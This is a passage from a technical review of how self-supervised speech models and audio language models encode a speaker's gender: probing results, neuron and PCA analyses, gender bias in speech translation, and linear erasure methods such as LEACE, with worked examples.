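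The first and last frames often contain silence, but a transformer can copy information about the voice into them from other frames. Feng, Hsu and Lee (2022), in *Silence is Sweeter Than Speech*, had already found something similar for speaker identity in HuBERT. They divided each recording into ten equal pieces and trained a classifier to identify the speaker from a weighted combination of them. The last piece, which tended to contain the most silence, received the most weight. When they shuffled the pieces of audio before encoding them, that piece still received the most weight in its new position.

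They then added a stretch of silence a tenth as long as the recording and tried to identify the speaker from one piece at a time:

| Piece used | Silence added at the start | Silence added at the end | No silence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added silence | 49.9% | 53.6% | – |
| Pieces of the original recording | 33.7–41.6% | 35.4–43.3% | 41.8–44.0% |

The added silence contains no voice, so HuBERT must have copied the speaker information there from the speech. The speech pieces also became less informative about the speaker, especially when the silence came before the speech. Feng and colleagues infer that the model gathers speaker information in silent frames, perhaps because those frames contain no speech sounds to encode.

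The same mechanism could explain Krishnan and colleagues' result, since gender is part of what identifies a speaker. But neither experiment shows whether silence or position matters for gender. Probing a pause inserted in the middle of each recording would help settle this. If gender appeared in the pause, dropping the first and last frames would not reliably remove it.

Herron and colleagues compared averages over the first second, the last second and the whole recording in pretrained models. For gender, the first and last seconds were about equally informative, and the whole recording was better than either. This is compatible with Krishnan and colleagues' pretrained models, in which gender was available nearly everywhere. For the other traits, the first second was clearly better than the last, the opposite of what Feng and colleagues found for identity. Herron and colleagues suggest that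 this may be because every voice command begins with the same wake phrase, which makes speakers easier to compare. Neither Herron's nor Feng's experiment covers the last layers of a model fine-tuned for transcription, where the concentration at the edges was strongest.

### Single neurons

Each transformer layer also contains a feed-forward block, which expands every frame's vector into a longer list of numbers and then compresses it again. In MelHuBERT the longer list has 3,072 entries, called neurons. Lin and colleagues counted a neuron as active in a frame if its value was among the largest 1%. They defined gender neurons as those active for at least 80% of speech sounds from one gender but not from the other.

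Most of these neurons were in the first layers, with few in the middle, and many also responded to a particular range of pitch. To test their importance, Lin and colleagues took the version trained to identify speakers and set the output weights of the "male" neurons to zero. The error rate rose by 22.4 points for men and 2.2 for women. Doing the same to the "female" neurons raised it by 18.6 points for women and 4.1 for men. The neurons therefore also carry information that helps distinguish speakers of the same gender, and removing them would not necessarily hide a speaker's gender.

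Clustering can separate speakers by gender without labels. Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, sorted i-vectors, an older kind of speaker embedding, into two clusters by similarity. One cluster was 97% male and the other 90% female. They used these clusters, together with clusters of speech sounds, to choose which neurons to keep when shrinking a model. The full wav2vec 2.0 model identified speakers with 75.2% accuracy. After they removed about 70% of its feed-forward parameters, accuracy was 70.7% with the chosen neurons protected and 63.4% with a standard method. But protecting the neurons for speech sounds helped at least as much as protecting those for voices, so the improvement can't be attributed to gender information alone.

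Neurons are also an unreliable unit for locating gender. The 2024 search found only weak groupings by gender and pitch in wav2vec 2.0, although probes predict gender from that model's vectors almost perfectly. A model can represent gender through small changes across many neurons, with none standing out, and a direction in the vector space can describe that pattern.

### Moving a voice along one direction

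Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions without labels. It first finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In *Interpreting Speaker Characteristics in the Dimensions of Self-Supervised Speech Features*, Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026) applied PCA to vectors averaged over each recording, using about 100 hours of LibriSpeech. They kept 50 directions and compared each with measurements of the voice.

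They looked most closely at layer 6 of WavLM Large. A recording's position along the first direction, where recordings differ most, correlated with both its average pitch and the speaker's gender. Loudness and speaking rate correlated with the second direction, and the average formants with later ones: F2 with the fourth, F3 with the 24th and F1 with the 26th. Recordings differ much less along most of these formant directions.

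The comparisons use 100 recordings that Janse van Rensburg and colleagues hand-picked for reliable measurements, but these came from only five men and five women. A direction unrelated to gender would still have a 2 in 252 (0.8%) chance of placing all five men on one side of all five women. Among 50 independent directions, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one would do so. The first direction is more credible than this suggests because it also tracks pitch and neighbouring layers gave similar results, but the links to the minor directions are less secure.

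A stronger test is to move a recording along a direction and listen to what changes. For every frame *n*, they computed

$$x_n^{\text{mod}} = x_n + \alpha\,\sigma\,v$$

Here *x* is the frame's vector, *v* is the direction (a vector of length 1), σ is the standard deviation of the recordings along *v*, and α is the number of standard deviations to move. For example, in two dimensions, let *x* = (1, 2), *v* = (0.6, 0.8), σ = 5 and α = 2. The formula adds 10 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8) to *x*, which gives (7, 10). The position along *v* rises from 2.2 to 12.2, while the position along the perpendicular direction, (−0.8, 0.6), stays at 0.4. A vocoder, a network that turns vectors back into sound, then produced the altered speech.

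Moving along the first direction varied the average pitch from about 100 to 300 Hz, a range of 19 semitones, which is more than twice the usual gap between men and women. Loudness changed by only about 5 decibels, and the sound quality remained good. The pitch levelled off beyond four standard deviations either way, probably because the vocoder was not trained on such vectors.

F2 and F3 also shifted steadily when Janse van Rensburg and colleagues moved along the directions for those formants, but F1 did not change systematically along its own direction. A direction can therefore correlate with a cue without controlling it. The lack of control over F1 is a serious gap for gender, because F1 differs more between men and women than the higher formants do, at least in the averages that Cartei and colleagues measured.

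The experiment also included no gender judgments of the altered voices, either from listeners or from a classifier. Changing the pitch of a sentence often fails to change the gender that people hear, so shifting the first direction may produce a high-pitched voice that still sounds male. Adding the same amount to everyone's vectors also wouldn't be enough to hide gender, because the distance between men's and women's vectors would stay the same.

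### Separating the voice from the words

Removing a direction erases everything that varies along it, so it is safe for transcription only if speech sounds vary along other directions, ideally at right angles to the one removed. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, tested this on models trained to predict upcoming frames. They averaged the vectors for each speaker and for each speech sound, then applied PCA to each set of averages to find the directions that distinguish speakers and those that distinguish sounds.

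In their largest model, they matched each of the top 20 speaker directions with the closest sound direction. The average similarity was 0.13, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction, which corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees. This is close to what chance would give, since almost any two directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and the closest of 39 random directions would have a similarity of about 0.11. The low value is still informative because Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, found that the leading speaker and sound directions were strongly aligned in the same network before training.

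Liu and colleagues then removed the speaker directions, one at a time, with

$$z' = z - (z \cdot v)\,v$$

which sets a vector's position along *v* to zero. After they removed all 40 directions for a set of 40 speakers, the error in identifying a speaker from one frame rose from 0.5% to 82.3%. The error in identifying speech sounds barely moved, from 25.2% to 25.4%. Guessing among 40 speakers would give an error of 97.5%, so some speaker information was left even here.

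The method was less effective on new speakers. With directions learned from 251 other people, the speaker error reached only 65.5%, compared with 69.0% for the much simpler method of subtracting each recording's average vector. Liu and colleagues' method was better for their main purpose, to make the same speech sound more similar across speakers, but it would protect identity poorly.

The separation is also less complete for gender than for speakers in general. Liu and colleagues ran PCA on the averages for every combination of speaker and sound, and only two of the top 13 directions were similar to both speaker and sound directions. These two separated men from women and also sorted the speech sounds. Some overlap is expected because formants carry both kinds of information. Removing gender along these directions should therefore remove some information about sounds, though the small rise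 in error after removing all 40 speaker directions suggests that the loss is small. Liu and colleagues don't report whether a probe could still detect gender afterwards.

While preparing the data, they noticed that LibriSpeech's documentation counted one apparently female reader among the 20 men in this set. If that label is wrong, a probe that classified all 40 speakers correctly would be scored as right on only 39 of them, or 97.5%.

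The general pattern holds for newer models. Mohamed and colleagues removed speaker directions step by step from HuBERT, wav2vec 2.0, WavLM and data2vec, and found that most of the variation between speech sounds remained in nearly every layer. Layers that separated speaker and speech-sound information more cleanly also tended to be better for recognising speech sounds. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (Gubian, Krehan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) proposes that models may generally keep different kinds of information in separate subspaces (sets of directions).

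Tone is a partial exception, because Gubian and colleagues found that tone and speaker directions were less separate than sound and speaker directions. This makes sense, since both tone and the speaker's voice involve pitch. Methods that remove gender with little harm to English transcription may do more harm in Mandarin, Vietnamese or Thai, so they need testing in those languages.

Removing speaker identity isn't a substitute for removing gender. Herron and colleagues discouraged speaker identity in a late layer during training. In that layer, the direction separating men from women in one dataset had little in common with the main direction separating speakers. They found this puzzling because gender had become harder to read there. The result suggests that some gender information can move out of the directions a speaker-removal method targets, which is a reason to fit the removal directly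 to gender labels.

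## Checking whether a model uses the speaker's gender, and through which cues

A probe can read gender from a model's vectors even if the model doesn't use it. In that case, removing gender protects the speaker's privacy without changing the output. If the model does use gender, removing it changes the output and may make it worse. To test whether a model uses gender, researchers need an output that should depend on the speaker's gender.

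Translation can test whether a model uses the speaker's gender when the English words don't indicate it, as in the choice between the French *né* and *née* for "born". A system that usually picks the right form for both men and women must be getting the speaker's gender from the voice. MuST-SHE, a test set built from TED talks, pairs each such word with its form in the other gender, so a program can count how often a system produces each form. The gender labels come from the speakers' public profiles.

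Some tests of gender bias in speech translation don't check whether a system infers gender from the speaker's voice. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 systems on several benchmarks, including WinoST. WinoST puts the gender information in the sentence itself, so a system could score perfectly without using any gender cues from the voice.

### Three translation systems compared

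Fucci and colleagues tested three systems on sentences in which speakers refer to themselves. One is an encoder-decoder model, whose decoder (the part that writes the translation) works directly from the speech encoder's vectors. The other two, ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T, connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, a set of layers that shortens the sequence of vectors and maps it into the text model's space. The table gives averages over Spanish, French and Italian. The probe scores are the attention probe's macro-F1 multiplied by 100.

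| | Encoder-decoder | ZeroSwot | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score before the adapter | – | 89.6 | 68.5 |
| Probe score on the vectors used for translation | 94.6 | 61.4 | 54.0 |
| Correct gender, women's words | 78.5% | 50.7% | 14.3% |
| Correct gender, men's words | 92.3% | 74.9% | 90.3% |
| Correct gender, all words | 85.6% | 62.8% | 53.4% |

The accuracy figures cover only the gender-marked words that a system translated with the expected word, in either its masculine or feminine form. These were 58% to 68% of the marked words. One of the researchers checked the remaining Italian translations by hand, and including them changed no score by more than three points.

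ZeroSwot loses about a third of its probe score at the adapter and SeamlessM4T about a fifth, probably because a text model's vectors mostly represent meaning, and the speaker's gender rarely affects the meaning of an English sentence. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss in SONAR, an encoder trained to give similar vectors to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. Probes on SONAR vectors predicted gender little or no better than always guessing the more common answer.

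Across the three systems and three languages, probe scores account for nearly all the variation in gender accuracy (*R*² = 0.99). This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the nine points come from only three models, and the three model averages alone give about the same *R*². The relationship is inconsistent within a single model, as SeamlessM4T's probe score rises from Spanish to French to Italian while its accuracy falls slightly. The models also differ in training data and design, either of which could affect both scores.

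A more direct check is to compare how often a system uses feminine forms for women and for men. A system that ignored the voice would use them about equally often. The encoder-decoder used them for 79% of women's words and 8% of men's, which is hard to explain unless it uses the voice. The figures are 51% and 25% for ZeroSwot, and 14% and 10% for SeamlessM4T. Men and women in the test set speak different sentences, so a gap as small as SeamlessM4T's could come from their topics.

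### Gender that a model encodes but doesn't use

Züfle and colleagues also tested two models that grade translations. The first, which they trained, uses Whisper's speech encoder. The second is Qwen2.5 Omni, a language model that accepts audio. Probes recovered the speaker's gender from both with high accuracy. But when one translation used the right gender and the other the wrong one, the Whisper-based grader scored the right translation higher only 51% to 53% of the time. Qwen2.5 Omni gave most pairs identical scores.

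The two graders seem to fail for different reasons. When Züfle and colleagues replaced each recording with an unrelated one, the Whisper-based grader's agreement with human ratings barely fell, so it was making little use of the speech. Qwen2.5 Omni's agreement collapsed, so it was using the speech, but apparently not the speaker's gender.

Even the encoder-decoder translator doesn't use all the gender information it has. Fucci and colleagues counted the words for which the probe correctly identified a woman but the translation was masculine. They found 33 in Spanish, 33 in French and 38 in Italian. Men were given feminine forms for two to four words per language. In one Spanish example, a woman calls herself a citizen and a bridge builder, and the system used the feminine *ciudadana* for "citizen" but the masculine *constructor* for "builder". The voice is the same for both words, so the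 difference probably comes from what the model has learned about the words.

### The masculine default

In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) measured the decoder's bias toward masculine or feminine forms without the voice. They studied the same encoder-decoder and several Conformer models, a related design that is less accurate on gender. All the models were trained on MuST-C, so the researchers could also count the masculine and feminine forms in the training data.

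For the words in the test, 68% to 71% of occurrences in the training data were masculine. Conti and colleagues replaced the encoder's output with zeros, which leaves the decoder with only the words it has already generated. The encoder-decoder's average preference for the masculine form was then 74% to 81%, higher than the share in the training data. For the Conformers, it was 63% to 64%.

The voice can override this preference. When one woman said "become", the training data favoured the masculine Italian *diventato* over the feminine *diventata* by 57% to 43%, and the decoder without audio favoured it by 85% to 15%. With the audio, the model gave the feminine form 99%. For 145 of the encoder-decoder's 197 feminine words in Spanish, the decoder alone preferred the masculine. The Conformers' choices followed their decoders' preferences more closely, which fits their lower accuracy for women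 (39% to 50%, compared with 77% to 81% for the encoder-decoder).

A masculine default can make average accuracy misleading. SeamlessM4T's overall accuracy of 53% looks like guessing, but the system was right for 90% of men's words and 14% of women's. The probe on the same vectors labelled most speakers as women, so the masculine forms probably come from the part of the system that writes the text, rather than from vectors that resemble a man's voice.

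### Masking parts of the sound

To find out which sounds determine the choice of gender, Conti and colleagues used a masking method that they had introduced in *The Unheard Alternative*. The program divides the spectrogram, a picture of the energy at each frequency over time, into small regions. It blanks out random sets of regions and records how the probabilities of the two forms change. The score for one masking is

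$$S = r_{\text{full}} - r_{\text{masked}}, \qquad r = \frac{P_{\text{chosen}}}{P_{\text{chosen}} + P_{\text{other}}}$$

Here *r* is the probability of the form the model chose divided by the combined probability of both forms, calculated once with the full sound and once after masking. A region's final score is the average over all maskings that included it.

Suppose a model translates "curious" into Italian and gives *curiosa* a probability of 0.80 and *curioso* 0.02. Masking a region that the model needs to recognise the word might reduce these to 0.20 and 0.005. The ratio between them is unchanged, so *S* is 0. Masking a region that carries gender might instead bring both to 0.20. *Curiosa*'s share of their combined probability then falls from 0.98 to 0.50, so *S* is 0.48. An older formula, which subtracts the drop in *curioso*'s probability from the drop in *curiosa*'s, would give both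 regions high scores (0.59 and 0.78).

Conti and colleagues then masked the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of the spectrogram to see whether the model would switch a word's gender. The encoder-decoder switched 41% of the words in Spanish, 47% in French and 37% in Italian, and the Conformers switched about as many. In the encoder-decoder, feminine words switched much more often (52% to 67%) than masculine ones (19% to 25%).

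A masculine default would produce this asymmetry, because without gender cues the decoder would tend to choose masculine forms for both women and men. But general damage to the audio could also make the model fall back on its default. Masking the same amount of audio at random would show how many of the switches depend on which regions are masked.

The word "I" had the highest score in 36% to 46% of the cases that switched, compared with 25% to 33% of all cases. Conti and colleagues conclude that the encoder-decoder links a gendered word to "I" and gets the speaker's gender from how "I" sounds. A text translation model uses "she" in a similar way, but "I" indicates gender only through the speaker's voice. The Conformers relied much less on "I" and related words.

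The position of "I" may also contribute, since the word often comes early in a sentence and Fucci and colleagues' attention probe relied most on the early part of each recording. Testing sentences where "I" comes late would help separate the two explanations.

### Does pitch matter less than the formants?

In the cases that switched, the average scores were highest between 350 and 2,500 Hz, with two peaks near the first and second formants. For Italian, the peaks were at about 500–900 and 1,200–1,600 Hz for masculine words and 800–1,100 and 1,400–1,800 Hz for feminine ones. Scores were lower between 80 and 350 Hz, where F0 lies. Conti and colleagues infer that the models depend more on the formants than on pitch, though they don't rule out a role for pitch.

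The result doesn't separate the two cues, because frequencies above the lowest band also carry pitch information. A voice at 120 Hz has harmonics at 120 and 240 Hz and 18 more between 350 and 2,500 Hz. A voice at 200 Hz has 11 in that range. The spacing between harmonics reveals F0, as it does over the telephone. How many of these harmonics a model can distinguish depends on its spectrogram's frequency resolution.

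This redundancy would lower the scores of the 80–350 Hz band even in a model that relied heavily on pitch, since masking the band leaves the harmonics above it. Harmonics are also strongest near the formants, so a model that used harmonic spacing might depend most on the same frequency regions as one that used formants.

Conti and colleagues report that, of the changes to a word's gender in the encoder-decoder, 99.9% involved masking at least one feature in the 80–350 Hz band. This isn't strong evidence that pitch matters, because the masked features usually spread across most frequencies and would be likely to include some in that band anyway.

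A better test, suggested by the listening experiments, is to resynthesise each sentence twice, once changing only F0 and once changing only the formants, and count how many translations change gender each time. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026) did something similar with language models that accept audio in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*. The strength of the models' gender stereotypes varied with the speaker's pitch, and changing the pitch of the recordings changed the answers. Although the models and task were different, the result is a reason not to dismiss pitch.

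Conti and colleagues also conclude that changing the pitch alone may not be enough to neutralise a voice. This is sensible advice, since changing only the pitch often fails with human listeners. But the masking results don't establish it for these models, because a pitch shifter moves every harmonic, not just those below 350 Hz.

### When the words and the voice disagree

What a person talks about can also affect a model's judgement of their gender. Liu, Mitra and colleagues tested this in *Voice or Stereotype?* (September 2026) on five models that take speech as input and reply in speech. They wrote first-person passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine and neutral topics, with no words that reveal the speaker's gender. One synthetic male voice and one synthetic female voice read the passages in each of three languages. The models had to answer in one word whether the voice sounded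 like a man's or a woman's.

The table gives the percentage of wrong answers. "Clash" means a male voice on a feminine topic or a female voice on a masculine one. Each language has at most 20 such recordings.

| Model | Voice and topic agree | Neutral topic | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-audio (OpenAI) | 2 | 29 | 100 | 85 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Live (Google) | 0 | 3 | 20 | 55 | 50 |
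| GLM-4-Voice (Zhipu) | 36 | 48 | 55 | 44 | 75 |
| Kimi-Audio (Moonshot) | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini (StepFun) | 3 | 27 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

The paper's most striking comparison is for gpt-audio, the worst of the five models, which was wrong 90% of the time when voice and topic clashed and 2% when they agreed. Liu and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that every model judges gender from the content and not the voice. The topic influenced every model, but Kimi-Audio made no mistakes on the clashing recordings in English or Spanish, and Step-Audio-2-mini followed the voice in most clashes.

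A model that used only the topic would also have low error rates when voice and topic agree. Those rates therefore don't prove that the models had the acoustic evidence and overrode it, although Liu and colleagues also take them as proof. The recordings on neutral topics are a better test. Gemini was wrong on only 3% of them, so it could identify gender from the voice, and the topic must have overridden the voice in many of the recordings where the two clashed. The evidence is weaker for gpt-audio, which was wrong on 29% of the neutral recordings.

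Other tests suggest that gpt-audio's underlying model can identify gender from a voice. *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) reports 92% to 98% accuracy for GPT-4o-audio, Gemini and a Qwen model when they answered. In Holtermann and colleagues' experiments, however, GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to name the speaker's gender because of a safeguard. Training a model not to infer gender from voices might make it rely more on the topic when a prompt requires an answer, though none of these studies tested this.

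In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (October 2026), Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues tested a similar conflict by giving six audio language models recordings along with text that contradicted the voice, for example by describing a female speaker as male. Averaged over conflicts about gender, emotion and sarcasm, the models followed the text 78% of the time. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe identified gender perfectly from layer 13 of the speech encoder onward, and the information was still present after the layers that connect the encoder to the language model. ZeroSwot loses gender at that connection, but the Qwen2-Audio result shows that this loss is not inevitable.

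Banerjee and colleagues then blocked Qwen2-Audio from using the false text in its middle layers while it wrote a free-form answer. The share of answers that followed the text fell from 100% to 38%, so the model could use the voice once the competing information was weaker. In a multiple-choice version, blocking the direct link between the text and the answer changed nothing. A model that ignores the voice with one prompt may use it with another, so an audit should test the prompts and answer formats that people will use.

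Holtermann and colleagues played eight models matched recordings of self-identified men and women speaking the same words. The models had to choose the better description of the speaker from pairs such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant". In Gemini 2.5 Pro, which showed the strongest effect, the odds of choosing the stereotypically male profession were about 1.9 times as high for men's voices as for women's. Three of the eight models showed no significant effect. Models that were better at identifying gender tended to stereotype more.

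There is less evidence on newer models. *RedVox* (2026), a safety benchmark, found that OpenAI's GPT-Realtime2 responded slightly less safely and fairly to men than to women. Phi-4-multimodal showed a small difference in the other direction, and the other six models showed no significant difference. But the benchmark doesn't test cases where the speaker's voice and the topic suggest different genders, so it can't show whether newer models still make gpt-audio's mistake.

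### What to check before removing gender

Removing gender from the voice doesn't necessarily make a model's output neutral. In *Acoustic-based Gender Differentiation in Speech-aware Language Models*, Choi, Seol and colleagues (2025) asked six LLaMA-Omni models spoken questions that each had a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female answer. The smallest model chose the male answer about 81% of the time with the original recordings and about 82% of the time after the researchers converted them to gender-neutral voices. The other models' preferences also hardly changed.

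The models already gave mostly the same answers to male and female voices, so there was little dependence on the voice to remove. Choi and colleagues suspect that the Whisper encoder causes the male preference, because the underlying language models had no consistent preference when given the questions as text. The training that connected each language model to the encoder could also be responsible.

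Some models default to "she" rather than "he". Liu and colleagues also asked their five models to summarise each passage using "he" or "she", or the equivalent in Spanish or Mandarin. On neutral topics, where half the voices were female, gpt-audio chose "she" in 22% of the summaries that used a gendered pronoun, Gemini in 80% and Kimi-Audio in 88%. A model can also use the voice for one output and largely ignore it for another. Kimi-Audio had named the speaker's gender correctly for every clashing recording in English, yet it defaulted to "she" in its English summaries.

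Four checks follow from this evidence, and each applies to a specific output, such as a transcript, a translation or a summary:

1. Play the model the same words in men's and women's voices and count how often the output changes. If it never does, removing gender should do little harm to that output, and it won't correct any bias either.
2. Keep the voice the same and vary the topic or the prompt. This shows how much of the apparent use of gender comes from the words, which removing it from the audio can't change.
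3. Change F0 and the formants separately, then together. This shows which cues an audio method has to alter, provided that the software changing the pitch leaves the formants in place.
4. Replace the encoder's vectors with zeros, or use gender-neutral voices, and record what the model produces. Zeros are unlike anything the decoder received in training, so it is worth trying both.

Results for men and women should be reported separately. If the encoder-decoder translator lost its gender information and then behaved like SeamlessM4T, its accuracy would fall from 79% to 14% for women but only from 92% to 90% for men. It would then need to get the speaker's gender from another source, such as the separate input that Gaido and colleagues preferred, or phrase the sentence without a gendered word.

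## Removing gender from a representation by linear erasure

Linear erasure applies one fixed formula to every vector an encoder produces, so that no linear classifier can predict gender from the results. It takes little compute because the encoder needs no retraining. The guarantee is exact, but it holds only for linear classifiers and only on the recordings used to fit the formula.

### Why equal averages defeat a linear classifier

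A linear probe gives each vector *x* a score, *w·x* + *b*, so the average score for women is the score of the women's average vector, and the same is true for men. If the two average vectors are equal, the average scores are equal too, whatever weights the probe has.

Individual scores still vary, but this variation can't reduce the loss. The loss functions of ordinary linear probes are convex, which means that the average loss over several scores is never less than the loss at their average score:

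$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(s, z) \mid z] \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(\mathbb{E}[s \mid z],\, z)$$

Here *s* is the score and *z* is the gender label. If women and men have the same average score, a probe that gives everyone that score does at least as well as the original probe, so no linear probe can beat a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) also proves the converse, that if no linear probe beats a constant guess under any convex loss, the class means must be equal. Linear erasure therefore means making the average vectors for women and men equal.

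### Removing what a classifier uses

An older method, iterative null-space projection, trains a classifier and then removes the direction it relies on. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, described it for text:

1. Train a linear classifier with weights *w* to predict gender.
2. Set every vector's position along *w* to zero, as Liu, Tang and Goldwater later did with speaker directions, so that the classifier gives all vectors the same score.
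3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common label.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on vectors for single words, labelled as male- or female-biased by comparing them with "he" and "she". After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy had fallen from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

Each round removes at least one dimension, which may carry useful information. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a classifier can use features that are merely correlated with an attribute, even when the attribute's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. For example, if most of the men in a speech dataset called by telephone, a gender classifier might rely partly on the sound of the line. Projection would then remove some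 information about the line and leave some about gender. With enough rounds, the method can remove all the information in the vectors.

Most of the rounds are unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction that joins the two class means. This single projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as the 35 rounds did, as expected from the theorem about equal means.

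### The LEACE formula

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the class means coincide while changing the vectors as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance they move. It needs no repeated training, because a formula gives the answer directly:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Reading from the right, each term does one job:

- *x* − E[*X*] centres the vector by subtracting the average of all vectors.
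- *W* whitens it, which means rescaling the space so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two directions are correlated. *W* is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ.
- *P* keeps only the part that varies with the gender label. For two genders, this is a single direction, the whitened difference between the class means.
- *W*⁺ undoes the whitening.

Subtracting the result from *x* removes that part and leaves the rest. When Σ has an ordinary inverse and there are two classes, the formula simplifies to

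$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

where δ is the difference between the class means and μ is the average of all vectors. Every vector moves parallel to the line between the class means, by a distance that depends on where it started.

LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than repeated projection when an attribute has many categories. Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech, which had 18 categories, from the 768-dimensional vectors of the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while twenty rounds of null-space projection removed 360 and a classifier still beat the majority baseline afterward.

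LEACE can make vectors longer. Belrose and colleagues found that erasing at every layer of some language models made the vectors grow until the calculation failed. They fixed this by blending LEACE with a perpendicular projection, which can't lengthen a vector.

### A worked example

Suppose each voice is a point (*x*₁, *x*₂). Women average (1, 0), men average (−1, 0), and there are equally many of each. Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5. Each group mean lies 1 away from the overall mean along *x*₁, which adds 1² to the variance of *x*₁:

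$$\Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{1.75}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

With δ = (2, 0) and μ = (0, 0), the fraction in the short formula is (*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂)/2. Multiplying it by δ and subtracting gives

$$r(x_1, x_2) = (x_1, x_2) - (x_1 - 0.5x_2,\; 0) = (0.5x_2,\; x_2)$$

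A woman at (2, 1) and a man at (−1, 1) both end up at (0.5, 1). Both groups now average (0, 0).

Setting *x*₁ to zero would also make the averages equal. But *x*₂ has the same average in both groups and is correlated with *x*₁, so LEACE can use it to restore part of *x*₁ without restoring the difference in averages. The average squared change with LEACE is 1.75, compared with 2 for setting *x*₁ to zero.

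Null-space projection does worse here. If the values follow bell curves, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to (2, −1) and is right 88% of the time. Removing that direction leaves the perpendicular direction, (1, 2), along which the group averages still differ, so a new classifier is right 65% of the time. A second round removes that direction too, mapping every voice to (0, 0).

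### What equal averages leave behind

In this example, the erased points follow the same bell curve for women and men, so even a non-linear classifier can do no better than guessing. This depends on the two groups having equal variances.

Now let *x*₂ have a variance of 0.2 among women and 1.8 among men. The average variance is still 1, so LEACE gives the same formula as long as the covariances within the two groups still average 0.5. After erasure, both groups have the same average, but women's values of *x*₂ cluster closer to zero than men's. A classifier that predicts "woman" whenever *x*₂ lies between −0.70 and 0.70 correctly classifies 88% of women and 60% of men, or 74% overall.

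Even a linear rule with a single cut-off can beat chance here. Answering "man" whenever *x*₂ exceeds 0.70 is right 62% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns loss and not accuracy. An audit that relies only on logistic regression would miss this rule, because the regression's loss is lowest when all the weights are zero.

Such differences are common in real vectors. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, applied LEACE to BERT vectors of short biographies. A neural network predicted the person's gender label with 99.4% accuracy before erasure and 98.6% after, compared with 53.5% for guessing. *TEMPER* (2026) reports the same pattern for face recognition, where LEACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to about chance but hardly affected a neural network's.

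Methods that target non-linear classifiers lose more of the other information in the vectors. Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method searches for a smaller space in which the whole distributions for the two genders match, not only their averages. Keeping 150 of BERT's 768 dimensions reduced the network's accuracy on gender to 55.9%, but accuracy at predicting a person's profession also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

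### Erasing gender from a speech recogniser, layer by layer

Researchers in speaker verification were using projection by 2004 to remove the effects of the recording channel, according to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026). *Information Retrieval for ZeroSpeech 2021* (2021) used null-space projection to make speech vectors less dependent on the speaker. This improved the comparison of speech sounds across speakers, but some speaker information remained.

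In 2024, Krishnan and colleagues applied LEACE to gender in large versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, both already fine-tuned to transcribe LibriSpeech. They used a procedure from Belrose and colleagues called concept scrubbing:

1. Run the recordings through the first layer and save the frame vectors.
2. Fit LEACE to those vectors and the gender labels.
3. Erase gender from the vectors and pass them to the next layer.
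4. Repeat up to the last layer.

The order matters because erasing gender at one layer changes the vectors at every later layer. At each layer, Krishnan and colleagues averaged the input and output vectors over each recording and trained linear probes on the averages. They used LibriSpeech, whose gender labels were probably judged by ear, and TIMIT, a set of sentences read by 630 Americans. TIMIT lists each speaker's gender, but the paper doesn't say who assigned it.

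Probes on the erased input performed close to chance at every layer. Probes on the output recovered gender almost completely in the early layers, but not in the last two. Krishnan and colleagues attribute this exception to the concentration of gender information in the first and last frames at those two layers.

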